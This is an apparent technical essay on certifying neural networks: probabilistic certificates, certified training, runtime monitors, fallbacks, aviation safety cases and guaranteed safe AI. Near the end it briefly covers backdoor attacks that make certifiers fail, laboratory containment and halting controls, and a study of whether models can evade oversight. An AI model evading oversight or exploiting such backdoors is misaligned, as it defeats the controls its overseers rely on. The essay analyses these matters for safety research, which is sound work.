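Three common methods deliberately give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. They only need to run the network, so they can handle networks that bound propagation cannot.

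Randomized smoothing changes the classifier. Instead of classifying an image x once, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ many times and returns the most common label. Suppose this label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every image within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The formula holds for any network, because moving the centre of the noise by a small distance can change the probability of any label only by a limited amount.

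Smoothing still covers all inputs within R. The uncertainty comes from estimating p. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, R is at most 2.5σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in 2019 and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 with a 50-layer network.

An attacker gains nothing by choosing the worst image within R, but can choose a change that R does not cover. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one of the 255 brightness steps moves the image by a distance of 1.5, three times the radius of 0.5. The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise. Smoothing lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisy images, and each certificate requires thousands of runs. The certificate applies only to the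 smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

### Conformal prediction and sampling

Conformal prediction assumes that future inputs come from the same source as a set of sample inputs. Suppose an engineer draws 999 inputs at random from the allowed region and measures how far each output lies from a centre fixed beforehand. A 1,000th input drawn the same way is equally likely to take any place when the outputs are ranked by distance, so the chance that its output lies farther from the centre than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If every output within the largest measured distance is safe, the new output has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe. This probability is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can give a lower one.

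The verifier NNV and its successor n2v both offer a conformal mode, which NNV's developers recommend for larger networks and input sizes. This mode may have produced NNV's 19 contradicted CIFAR-100 proofs in the 2025 competition, though the organisers don't say which of NNV's methods was used. If so, the proofs may have been correct statements about random inputs that the competition scored as statements about all inputs.

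Simple sampling depends on the same assumption but bounds how common violations are. If n independent random inputs show no violation, then with 95% confidence, violations make up at most about 3/n of the inputs. After a million tests without a violation, that bound is about three in a million, so a network that makes one decision a second could still violate the property about once every four days.

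Neither method protects against someone who chooses the inputs. In one of the SoundnessBench networks, with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, planted counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest known correctly classified point. A cube reaching that far in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the allowed region, so random sampling would practically never hit it. For a language model, a company could sample a million prompts from last month's users and bound the rate of harmful answers. That bound would be of little use for predicting the rate among next month's users if their habits change, and of almost no use against a person who keeps trying prompts until one works.

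### When a weaker guarantee is worth more

Suppose a sound verifier proves 400 of 1,000 cases safe, while a probabilistic method certifies 900, each with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, fewer than one of the 900 certificates is wrong. The probabilistic method is clearly better if the inputs vary naturally, as with sensor noise, and one failure is tolerable. The 400 proofs may be worth more if an attacker can search for a wrong certificate, or if a single failure could bring down an aircraft.

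That comparison is possible only because the second method has a known error rate. Nobody knows how often bugs make a supposedly sound verifier wrong, or how often SobolBox is wrong. Smoothing, conformal prediction and sampling each have a known error rate if their assumptions hold. Livshits and colleagues asked the designers of soundy software tools to state what their analysis ignores, and the same request makes sense for probabilistic certificates, which should give the source of their inputs, the probability and the confidence level. The competition's results have no place for any of these, and list a conformal verdict in the same "verified" column as a proof.

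## What can be done with inputs that cannot be proved safe?

Airbus's engineers could trace an Astrée alarm back through the code to its cause, but engineers cannot do the same for an unproved image region. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the region contains about 10^3,780 images. A person can look at the original and agree that its label should stay the same throughout the region, but cannot check by eye whether the network gives every image that label.

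Engineers can retrain the network so that more proofs succeed, claim less about its safety, hand the unproved inputs to another system, or check inputs while the network is running.

### Training a network to be provable

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. With two labels, if the right label's score exceeds the other's by a margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Certified training replaces m with a verifier's lower bound on the margin across all allowed perturbations. The most common form computes this bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval method described earlier.

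Suppose a network gives an image scores of 3 and 1, so the margin is 2 and the ordinary loss is 0.13. If the intervals for the two scores run from 1.5 to 4.5 and from −0.5 to 2.5, the worst margin is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the IBP loss is 1.31. Training reduces this loss partly by narrowing the intervals. If they shrink to run from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst margin is 1, the IBP loss is 0.31, and the intervals prove that the label cannot change. Among networks that compute the same function, those with tighter interval bounds have a lower IBP loss.

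Tighter relaxations have generally trained worse networks than looser interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loss, which changes more smoothly with the weights when the bounds come from intervals.

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and computes the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. This underestimates the worst case, while IBP overestimates it. Newer methods combine the two, for example as

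(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

De Palma set α to 0.004 for perturbations of up to 2/255 and to 0.5 for those of up to 8/255. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only over a small box around the input that the attack found. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but this cannot produce a false certificate, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

The latest methods also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. The table shows results for ReLU networks trained this way, each with a teacher of the same architecture. The last row comes from De Palma, and the others come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly.

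| Images | Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Teacher's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 94.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 35.8% | 53.7% | 73.6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 1/255 | 28.2% | 40.1% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 14.0% | 28.2% | 40.3% |

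Two other results have higher certified accuracy. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLUs, reaches 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 54.8% clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned an existing method more thoroughly and reached 30.7% on TinyImageNet, with 39.8% clean accuracy.

### What certified training costs

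The table understates the loss of accuracy, because adversarial training has already lowered the teachers' accuracy. The CIFAR-10 teacher for the larger radius is 15 points less accurate than the one for the smaller radius.

De Palma's results at 2/255 show the effect of this sacrifice. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, failed to break the teacher on 73.3% of the test images, but the verifier proved only 1.2% of a 500-image sample robust with up to ten minutes per image. For the certified network, the figures were 70.7% under attack and 64.6% proved. Out of 1,000 ordinary photographs, the teacher misclassifies about 118, and about 720 are unresolved, meaning neither broken by the attack nor proved robust. With the certified network, only about 61 are unresolved, but it misclassifies about 185, which is 67 more than the teacher.

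Coding rules for flight software also make proofs easier, by banning constructs that an analyser handles badly. Programmers can usually follow them and still compute the same results. Certified training changes a network's outputs and can lower its accuracy, so it suits a network that can lose some accuracy, such as a digit classifier, much better than one that already performs poorly.

Progress has been slow at larger radii. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned all the methods equally, plain IBP training reached 35.4% certified and 51.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A much newer method that mixes in attacks reached 35.3% and 54.2%. They also found that researchers commonly tune settings on the test images they use for the final score. Tuning on separate images gave worse results, so published figures, including those in the table, are probably somewhat too high.

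Computing time is a smaller obstacle. De Palma's training runs took between about five hours on CIFAR-10 and four days on the reduced ImageNet, and verification took between under eight hours and about twelve days.

### Building the bound into the architecture

A designer can also choose layers that cannot magnify a change in the input. A network built from such layers is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs are never farther apart than the inputs that produced them. If the network returns a single score whose sign decides the label, a score of 0.5 proves that no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and no search.

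Ordinary layers do not allow useful certificates of this kind, because their magnification limits multiply. With 32 layers that can each magnify a change by 1.1, the limit for the whole network is 21, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so they rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. Attention has no simple magnification limit, so LipNeXt replaces it with a step that shifts some of the values at each image position to a neighbouring position.

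This approach scales much further than bound propagation. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1, a separately trained model of the same size reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% clean accuracy.

These radii limit the straight-line distance between two images, as in randomized smoothing, so they are not comparable with those in the table. A radius of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, allows each colour value to change by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Still, the results show that a network's size alone does not prevent certification if its designers plan for it from the start.

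### Claiming less

Inputs are also easier to prove safe against a smaller range of perturbations. On the six-layer digit network that Afzal and colleagues tested, reducing the perturbation radius from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the share of images proved safe from 12% to 48%. The network was the same, but the proofs no longer covered perturbations between 0.03 and 0.05.

Whether it is acceptable to exclude inputs from a proof depends on why they can be ignored. The standards for ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, limit aircraft ground speed to 600 knots. A proof that covers speeds only up to that limit leaves out no real encounters if no aircraft ever exceeds it. HCAS, a simplified open-source version of the horizontal system, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, so a proof for HCAS doesn't cover encounters at any other speed. Christensen,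 Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones.

Katz and colleagues also stated their ACAS Xu properties over limited parts of the input space, such as encounters with a distant aircraft. Those limits are part of the description of what the system should do. If an engineer instead limited a property to the regions where the verifier had proved it, inputs from the remaining regions would still occur in flight, and something would have to handle them.

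### The ACAS Xu hybrid

In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed such a design for ACAS Xu. The original system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for current avionics. Networks under 3 megabytes can replace the table, but they do not reproduce it exactly. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), such networks agree with the table in only about 57% to 70% of the states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. Their average agreement is much higher because it includes the states that require none.

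The hybrid keeps the network and adds a "safety net", an extract from the original table. Christensen and colleagues describe how Damour's team built it:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's own parameter values.
2. Use the fast verifier DeepPoly to check whether all the advice that the network can give in a box agrees with the table.
3. Pass the undecided boxes to two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet.
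4. Store the table's entries for every box that still has no proof.

During flight, the system first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If so, it uses the table's advice, and otherwise it runs the network. The hybrid therefore always agrees with the table within the verified domain. The system treats true and false alarms the same way, so a false alarm only adds the few bytes needed to store its box.

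The team tested 304,000 boxes, all for one pair of aircraft speeds and zero time until closest approach. In the two best designs, the network agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, leaving 4% to 5% for the fallback. The stored extracts took up 162 and 39 kilobytes. One extract is four times as large as the other even though the rates are nearly equal, so the rates may not directly measure the share of boxes stored. The extracts would also have to grow to cover other speeds and times.

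Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS, and published the code. They ran each network at every point of its table's grid, about 2 million points for HCAS and 36 million for VCAS, and stored the points where it was wrong. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the data. The finished systems were almost a thousand times smaller than the original HCAS table and more than ten times smaller than the VCAS table.

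This method raises no false alarms, because it tests each grid point directly instead of bounding a region, but it proves nothing about the states between grid points, where a real aircraft usually is. Damour's boxes cover those states too. A system could round each state to the nearest grid point before running the network, which would restore the guarantee but make the inputs coarser.

Examining thousands of failures together can also reveal a cause that is not apparent from a single unproved region. This is the closest equivalent here to an Airbus engineer finding a faulty block. The HCAS networks made far more errors than the VCAS networks, and Christensen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because HCAS takes angles as inputs. −180° and 180° are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of the input range. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine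 would remove the jump, though they have not yet tested this.

The hybrid depends on the table already containing the right answer for every state. Nobody has such a table for photographs or conversations.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Certified accuracy is measured on a set of test images, so it guarantees nothing about a new image. A system that needs such a guarantee has to verify the region around the new image before acting, and use a fallback if the proof fails.

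Sending unproved inputs to a fallback while the system is running requires a fast verifier. One published CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 63.2% at 2/255 when the verifier can spend a long time splitting cases, but only 51.4% with fast linear bounds. A system limited to the fast bounds could send up to about half of all photographs to the fallback. The system also has no access to the right label, so a certificate shows only that the network's label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong.

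Some safety rules concern a single input and its output rather than a region of inputs, so a program can check them each time the network runs. An example is "If the other aircraft is far away, advise clear of conflict." *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a final layer that changes any answer that breaks such a rule. This guaranteed the safety rules for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with no unresolved cases. The method cannot enforce robustness this way, because robustness also depends on the network's answers to neighbouring inputs.

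### Monitors built from past activations

A monitor is a less computationally demanding check that warns when a network's internal values look unfamiliar. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes two common ways to build one from the training data. The first records the lowest and highest values each neuron takes, which gives a box. The second records only whether each neuron is above or below a threshold, which gives a pattern of ons and offs. At run time, the monitor warns if the new values lie outside the box or form a pattern it has not recorded.

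Verification also uses boxes as an abstract domain, but those boxes contain all the values the network can produce, while a monitor's box contains only the values it has produced so far. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't prove safety, and a warning may only mean that the training data was incomplete.

Most of a monitor's warnings can be false alarms. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), a network misclassified about 3.3% of traffic signs, but its monitor warned about 32.9% of all signs. Even if the monitor caught every error, at least 90% of its warnings were for signs the network had classified correctly.

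The remedy was to accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in up to γ neurons. With 40 monitored neurons, setting γ to 2 admits up to 820 additional patterns for each recorded one. This reduces warnings, but some of the admitted patterns may belong to errors. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes the same tradeoff for boxes, which cause false warnings when they are too tight and miss errors when they are too loose. More training data can only enlarge a box, so it reduces false warnings but never catches more errors.

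*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a monitor that can answer "uncertainty" as well as accept or reject an input. The monitor keeps one set of boxes for inputs that the network classified correctly and another for those it misclassified. It accepts an input that lies only in the first set, returns "uncertainty" if the input lies in both, and rejects everything else. Much like a verifier's "unknown", frequent uncertainty is ambiguous. It can mean that the boxes are too coarse, or that the network itself does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

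### What a false alarm costs when there is a fallback

Suppose a system makes one decision a second, or 86,400 a day, and a sound verifier checks each one. The verifier raises an alarm on 2% of them, or 1,728 a day. The network would fail on 0.1% of all decisions, about 86 a day, so the other 1,642 alarms are false. This alarm rate is realistic for an easy task, since the digit classifier in the table would leave at most 1.5% of images unproved at a radius of 0.1.

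If the fallback is always safe, the system never fails in the way the verifier checks for. With a perfect verifier, the system would use the fallback 86 times a day instead of 1,728, but it would be no safer. The false alarms reduce availability, the share of time the network can be used, by 1.9 percentage points.

How much this loss matters depends on the fallback. A table lookup takes almost no time. If a person must spend ten minutes on each case, as Tencent's reviewers did on each software alarm, 1,728 alarms a day take 288 hours of work, which requires twelve people working at all hours.

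False alarms do affect safety if the fallback can fail. With a failure rate of 1%, it would fail about 17 times a day, and 16 of those failures would be on inputs that the network would have handled safely. The system is still much better than the network alone, which would fail 86 times. In general, if a is the alarm rate, t the rate at which the network would fail, and f the fallback's failure rate, the fallback improves safety only if

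a · f < t, or f < t/a.

Here t/a, the share of alarms that are true, is 5%. A fallback that fails more often than that makes the system less safe than one with no verifier. More false alarms lower this limit, so a system with an imprecise verifier needs a better fallback. If the fallback is a person, the failure rate f may also rise as the person tires.

### When the exchange fails

Some systems have no safe fallback. A delivery robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and collision-avoidance advice is useless if it arrives ten minutes late. A chatbot can often refuse to answer, which may be safe enough. But no sound verifier can yet handle a whole chatbot, so every prompt would raise an alarm and be refused.

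An average alarm rate also does not show when the alarms occur. The ACAS Xu networks disagree with the original table mostly in states that require a manoeuvre, so a fallback that handles a small share of all states may handle a large share of the dangerous ones. This does no harm if the fallback is the table itself, but a human operator would get most of the calls in dangerous situations.

Switching between the network and the fallback can itself be dangerous. ACAS X rules out some sequences of advice, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent. If the network and the fallback follow different policies, switching between them may produce a bad sequence even when each gives sensible advice on its own. The ACAS Xu hybrid avoids this because both of its parts agree with the same table.

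An attacker can also cause alarms. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) tampered with the training of networks so that an attacker could later make certification fail at will. Each failure sends a decision to the fallback. If an attacker triggered alarms on half the decisions in the example, the fallback would get 43,200 calls a day, 25 times the number its designers had planned for.

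An attacker who can choose the inputs doesn't need to tamper with the training. Inputs close to a boundary between two labels have neighbours with a different label, so no verifier can certify them. An attacker who finds such inputs can keep sending them, and a more precise verifier wouldn't help because every alarm they raise is true.

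## Can a safety case rest on incomplete certification?

A company that adds a fallback to its network still has to convince a regulator or a customer that the whole system is safe enough. In many industries it does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, following the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

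### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this warehouse robot fails to stop for a person at most once in a million encounters". No single piece of evidence can establish that, so the argument divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The writers also look for defeaters, which are doubts that would break the argument even if all the evidence were genuine. The robot's case might include these claims:

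| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise does not change the network's label | Robustness certificates for recorded images | The verifier left some images unproved |
| The label is right | Tests on images that people have labelled | Few test images show people in dark clothing |
| The recorded images resemble future ones | Records from the sites where the robot will work | A customer installs new lighting |
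| The robot stops when the network reports a person | Brake tests and analysis of the control software | The brakes wear out |

A robustness certificate supports only the first of the four claims, and the broad claim can fail if any of them does. When the verifier cannot prove robustness for some images, the writers also have to decide how much of the first claim they can still make.

### What the alarm rate allows an engineer to claim

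Suppose an engineer picks n images at random from the robot's normal operation and runs a sound verifier on the region around each. Let a be the long-run share of regions that raise an alarm, and t the share that contain a real violation. A sound verifier never proves a region that contains a violation, so

t ≤ a.

The engineer cannot tell whether an unproved region is safe. Without other evidence, the engineer must count every alarm as a possible failure, so cannot claim a failure rate below the alarm rate, a.

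The engineer does not know a exactly, only that k of the n regions raised alarms. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of a at which k or fewer alarms would have a probability of just 5%. Here are the limits for samples in which exactly 1% of the regions raised alarms:

| Regions sampled | Alarms | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% |
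| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.02% |

A larger sample gives a more exact estimate of the alarm rate, but it does not lower the rate. With an alarm rate of 1%, the engineer cannot use the proofs to claim a failure rate below 1%.

If n regions produce no alarms, the upper limit p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million regions, all proved. A single alarm raises the requirement to 4.7 million.

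The verifier also has to be precise enough that its actual alarm rate is far below the claimed one. If the actual rate were exactly one in a million, a sample of 3 million would be free of alarms only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of an alarm-free sample, the rate would have to be about one in 28 million. The best digit classifier in the previous section has a certified accuracy of 98.5% at a radius of 0.1. The remaining 1.5% is 15,000 times too high for a claim of one in a million.

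Computing time is a smaller problem. One machine would take 11 years to check 3 million regions at 116 seconds each, the competition's limit for ACAS Xu, but a thousand machines would finish in about four days.

In slides from 2022, Airbus engineers applied similar statistics to surrogate models, which replace a slow calculation with a fast approximation. They call a surrogate (1 − ε)-safe if it overestimates the true value with probability at least 1 − ε. To estimate this probability, they count results on independent random inputs and apply Bernstein's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can differ from the true average. This is looser than the exact calculation above, giving a limit of about 8/n instead of 3/n for a sample with no failures.

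### What the bound assumes

The sampled regions must be independent and come from the same source as those the network will process in use. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, but perhaps only a few dozen separate encounters with people. It is also hard to show that a data set represents future use. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a project by Airbus Protect and two partners for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes tests of many methods for judging this. None of the methods measured representativeness directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

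The verifier must be sound for the network as deployed, but rounding errors and bugs can make it unsound. The network must also stay the same. If the engineer retrains it on the sampled images, it may do better on those images than on new ones, so the engineer needs a fresh sample.

The engineer may, however, keep working on the alarms with slower or better verifiers. If a new tool later proves a region safe, that region was safe all along, however much effort the proof took. The relevant rate is therefore that of the alarms left after this work, as Airbus counted the alarms left after its engineers had tuned Astrée.

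The property must also rule out the failures that matter. A network that labels every image "no person" is stable. A verifier could prove 3 million regions without an alarm, and the engineer could correctly claim that the label is unstable at most once in a million times, but the robot would never stop for anyone. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts a proof only if the network labels the image correctly, but a one-in-a-million claim would then require 3 million labelled images.

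### Combining proofs with tests

Ordinary testing has no alarm rate, because it doesn't depend on what a verifier can prove. If the network gives the right answer on 3 million random labelled images, its error rate on such images is at most about one in a million, with 95% confidence. A certificate adds a guarantee about all the neighbours of each image. The alarm rate therefore limits claims about whole regions. Those claims matter when an attacker, or an unlucky combination of sensor errors, might produce the worst input in a region.

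Partial proofs can make testing cheaper. Suppose the proofs rule out every failure that matters in 99% of cases, and the engineer knows this share. Only the other 1% needs testing. If m random inputs from unproved regions show no failure, the failure rate among such inputs is at most about 3/m, and the overall rate is at most

0.01 × 3/m.

With m = 30,000, the overall limit is one in a million, using a hundredth of the tests needed without the proofs. A fallback that handles the alarms helps in the same way, because the overall failure rate becomes the alarm rate multiplied by the fallback's failure rate. But the 30,000 tests provide little evidence about safety under attack, because an attacker would look for failures in the unproved 1%. If the proofs show only that labels are stable, the engineer still has to check that the labels are correct in the proved 99%.

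### Formal methods in aircraft software

Aviation authorities accept software whose developers followed a prescribed process, and do not ask for a failure probability. Souyris and Delmas explain that the established techniques for assessing how hardware contributes to safety do not work for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the necessary probability either. The most serious failures of an airliner's systems must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours without a failure.

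The prescribed process is the standard DO-178C. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows a formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. Applicants have to show that their method is sound and justify its assumptions, but the method does not have to be complete. Where a proof fails, they can go back to testing. Even if every proof succeeds, they still have to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program.

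Developers of critical software must also trace their code to requirements and measure how much of it their tests execute. Both checks help to reveal functions that the requirements don't call for. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither works for neural networks. The code for a ReLU network mostly multiplies, adds and compares numbers with zero, so a few inputs may execute all of it, whatever the network learned in training. Tracing fails because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

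Engineers therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour, and formal methods are one candidate. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou to examine a collision avoidance network from Boeing. When another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turned away from it, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The second result does not prove that anything is safe, but it is useful because the designers now know what to correct.

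Cofer, of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, suggests starting where risk or complexity is low. If a failure would have only minor consequences, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. If the consequences would be more serious, the network should have only a few well-defined sensor inputs, and the applicant should justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer says that complex networks, such as those that interpret images, cannot yet meet these demands.

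### The bearing network

In a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to EASA's April 2023 report on the project, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong answer does not immediately endanger a flight.

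Collins engineers describe the verification of such a network in more detail. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the requirements into mathematical properties. Monotonicity means roughly that the estimated life should not rise when a series of readings shows increasing wear. Stability means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate. If f(x) is the estimate for readings x, a global form of stability would be

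|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted x and every x′ within δ of x.

Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with local ones, one for each point in the test data, so that existing tools could handle the problem. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a local property, with simulations that search for counterexamples.

These proofs leave out every input that is not close to a test point. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to justify the replacement and limit the error it introduces. The earlier calculation could supply a statistical limit. If 1,000 test points came independently from real operation and the verifier proved stability around all of them, at most 0.3% of future points would have an unstable neighbourhood, with 95% confidence. This is still much weaker than the global property, which allows no exceptions.

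EASA identifies scalability as the main remaining problem, especially for networks with many inputs. Collins has contributed three versions of the network, with different input sizes and numbers of filters, to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues say the aim is to give tool developers a realistic example from future avionics.

When a network has few inputs, engineers can cover the gaps between test points. Arthur Clavière of Collins describes a method that repeatedly divides the whole input space and uses formal verification to bound the network's error, without needing statistics. The computation required depends strongly on the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs, but 10^20 for twenty.

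A more precise verifier does not help if the property is false. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes an Airbus test of the local stability of a small network that predicts stress. The inputs could vary by 5%, and every output had to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Attacks and bounds together settled most of the 1,000 test points, and about 45% of the points were unstable. For those, the engineers must change the network or decide that the property was too strict.

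### EASA's rules for machine learning

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, for systems that assist people (Level 1). The second version, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and added systems that work in a team with people (Level 2). It sets out a process called learning assurance, which extends the usual development process with steps for preparing data, training a model and verifying the model. Robustness proofs can serve as evidence in the verification steps.

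The guidance is not a regulation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a new version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3).

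The applications studied in EASA's research project show why regulators began with systems that assist people. The targets were a 10% word error rate for transcribing air traffic control instructions and 95% accuracy for finding damage on aircraft. With error rates this high, safety has to come from the person who checks the result. It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough for a network that acts without such a check. NASA (2024) lists relevant and necessary kinds of evidence for learned components in aircraft, including formal methods, but does not say when the evidence is sufficient.

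### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want safety arguments for advanced AI to depend much more on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose systems with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

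For collision avoidance, the world model could be a set of equations for the motion of two aircraft, and the specification could be a minimum distance between them. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm never occurs.

Under this approach, a language model could write a small control program, for example for part of a power grid, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. A simple checker would then accept or reject the proof. This would not require verifying the language model's weights, which no sound verifier can yet do for a large model.

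False alarms would do less harm here than in most of the earlier cases. If the checker rejects a safe program, the language model can write another. It could also learn to write programs that are easy to verify, much as Airbus's code generator produced the repetitive code that suited Astrée. But if it keeps trying until a program passes, that program may pass only because of a bug in the checker or a gap in the world model. A program that passes after 10,000 rejections should therefore be trusted less than one that passes the first time.

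Andrew Dickson criticised such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), mainly because of the world model. Proofs start from exact rules, but physics, chemistry and biology do not provide a complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Even if they did, the verifier would need extremely accurate data about starting conditions. Dickson expects guarantees only about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods, and thinks that most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes a dangerous pathogen, a verifier would have to predict what unfamiliar sequences do in the human body.

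Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She stresses that the guarantees hold relative to a world model and do not provide certainty about the world itself. The approach also does not need a model of everything, since it can start with well-defined tasks. Engineers already rely on simplified models to decide that bridges and aircraft are safe.

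Narrowing the property makes some of Dickson's examples easier to verify. A verifier might prove that the synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list, which is a statement about software. But biologists would have to compile the list, and the proof would not show that their choices were right.

A world model can also over-approximate, including every outcome that might occur, instead of being exact. As with other over-approximations, the usual result is false alarms. If the model classifies every unfamiliar sequence as possibly dangerous, the verifier will be sound but will reject a great deal of harmless research.

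Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal verification in time to help. This objection is weaker now that language models write sound rules for verifiers and have helped build the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. But better provers do not correct a wrong world model, and a flawless proof based on one can still lead people to approve a dangerous system.

### What laboratories' safety cases rest on

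Companies that develop the most capable AI models have also begun to use safety cases. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them. It also said that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and from there to release.

None of the safeguards in the announcement requires a proof about a network's weights. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Evidence about these measures comes from tests and experience.

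Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted safety arguments into four types in *Safety Cases*. Developers can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that external controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. OpenAI's containment and halting system belong to the second type. Google DeepMind researchers developed an example of the first type in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They tested whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own situation, since a model that fails at both is unlikely to deceive its developers successfully.

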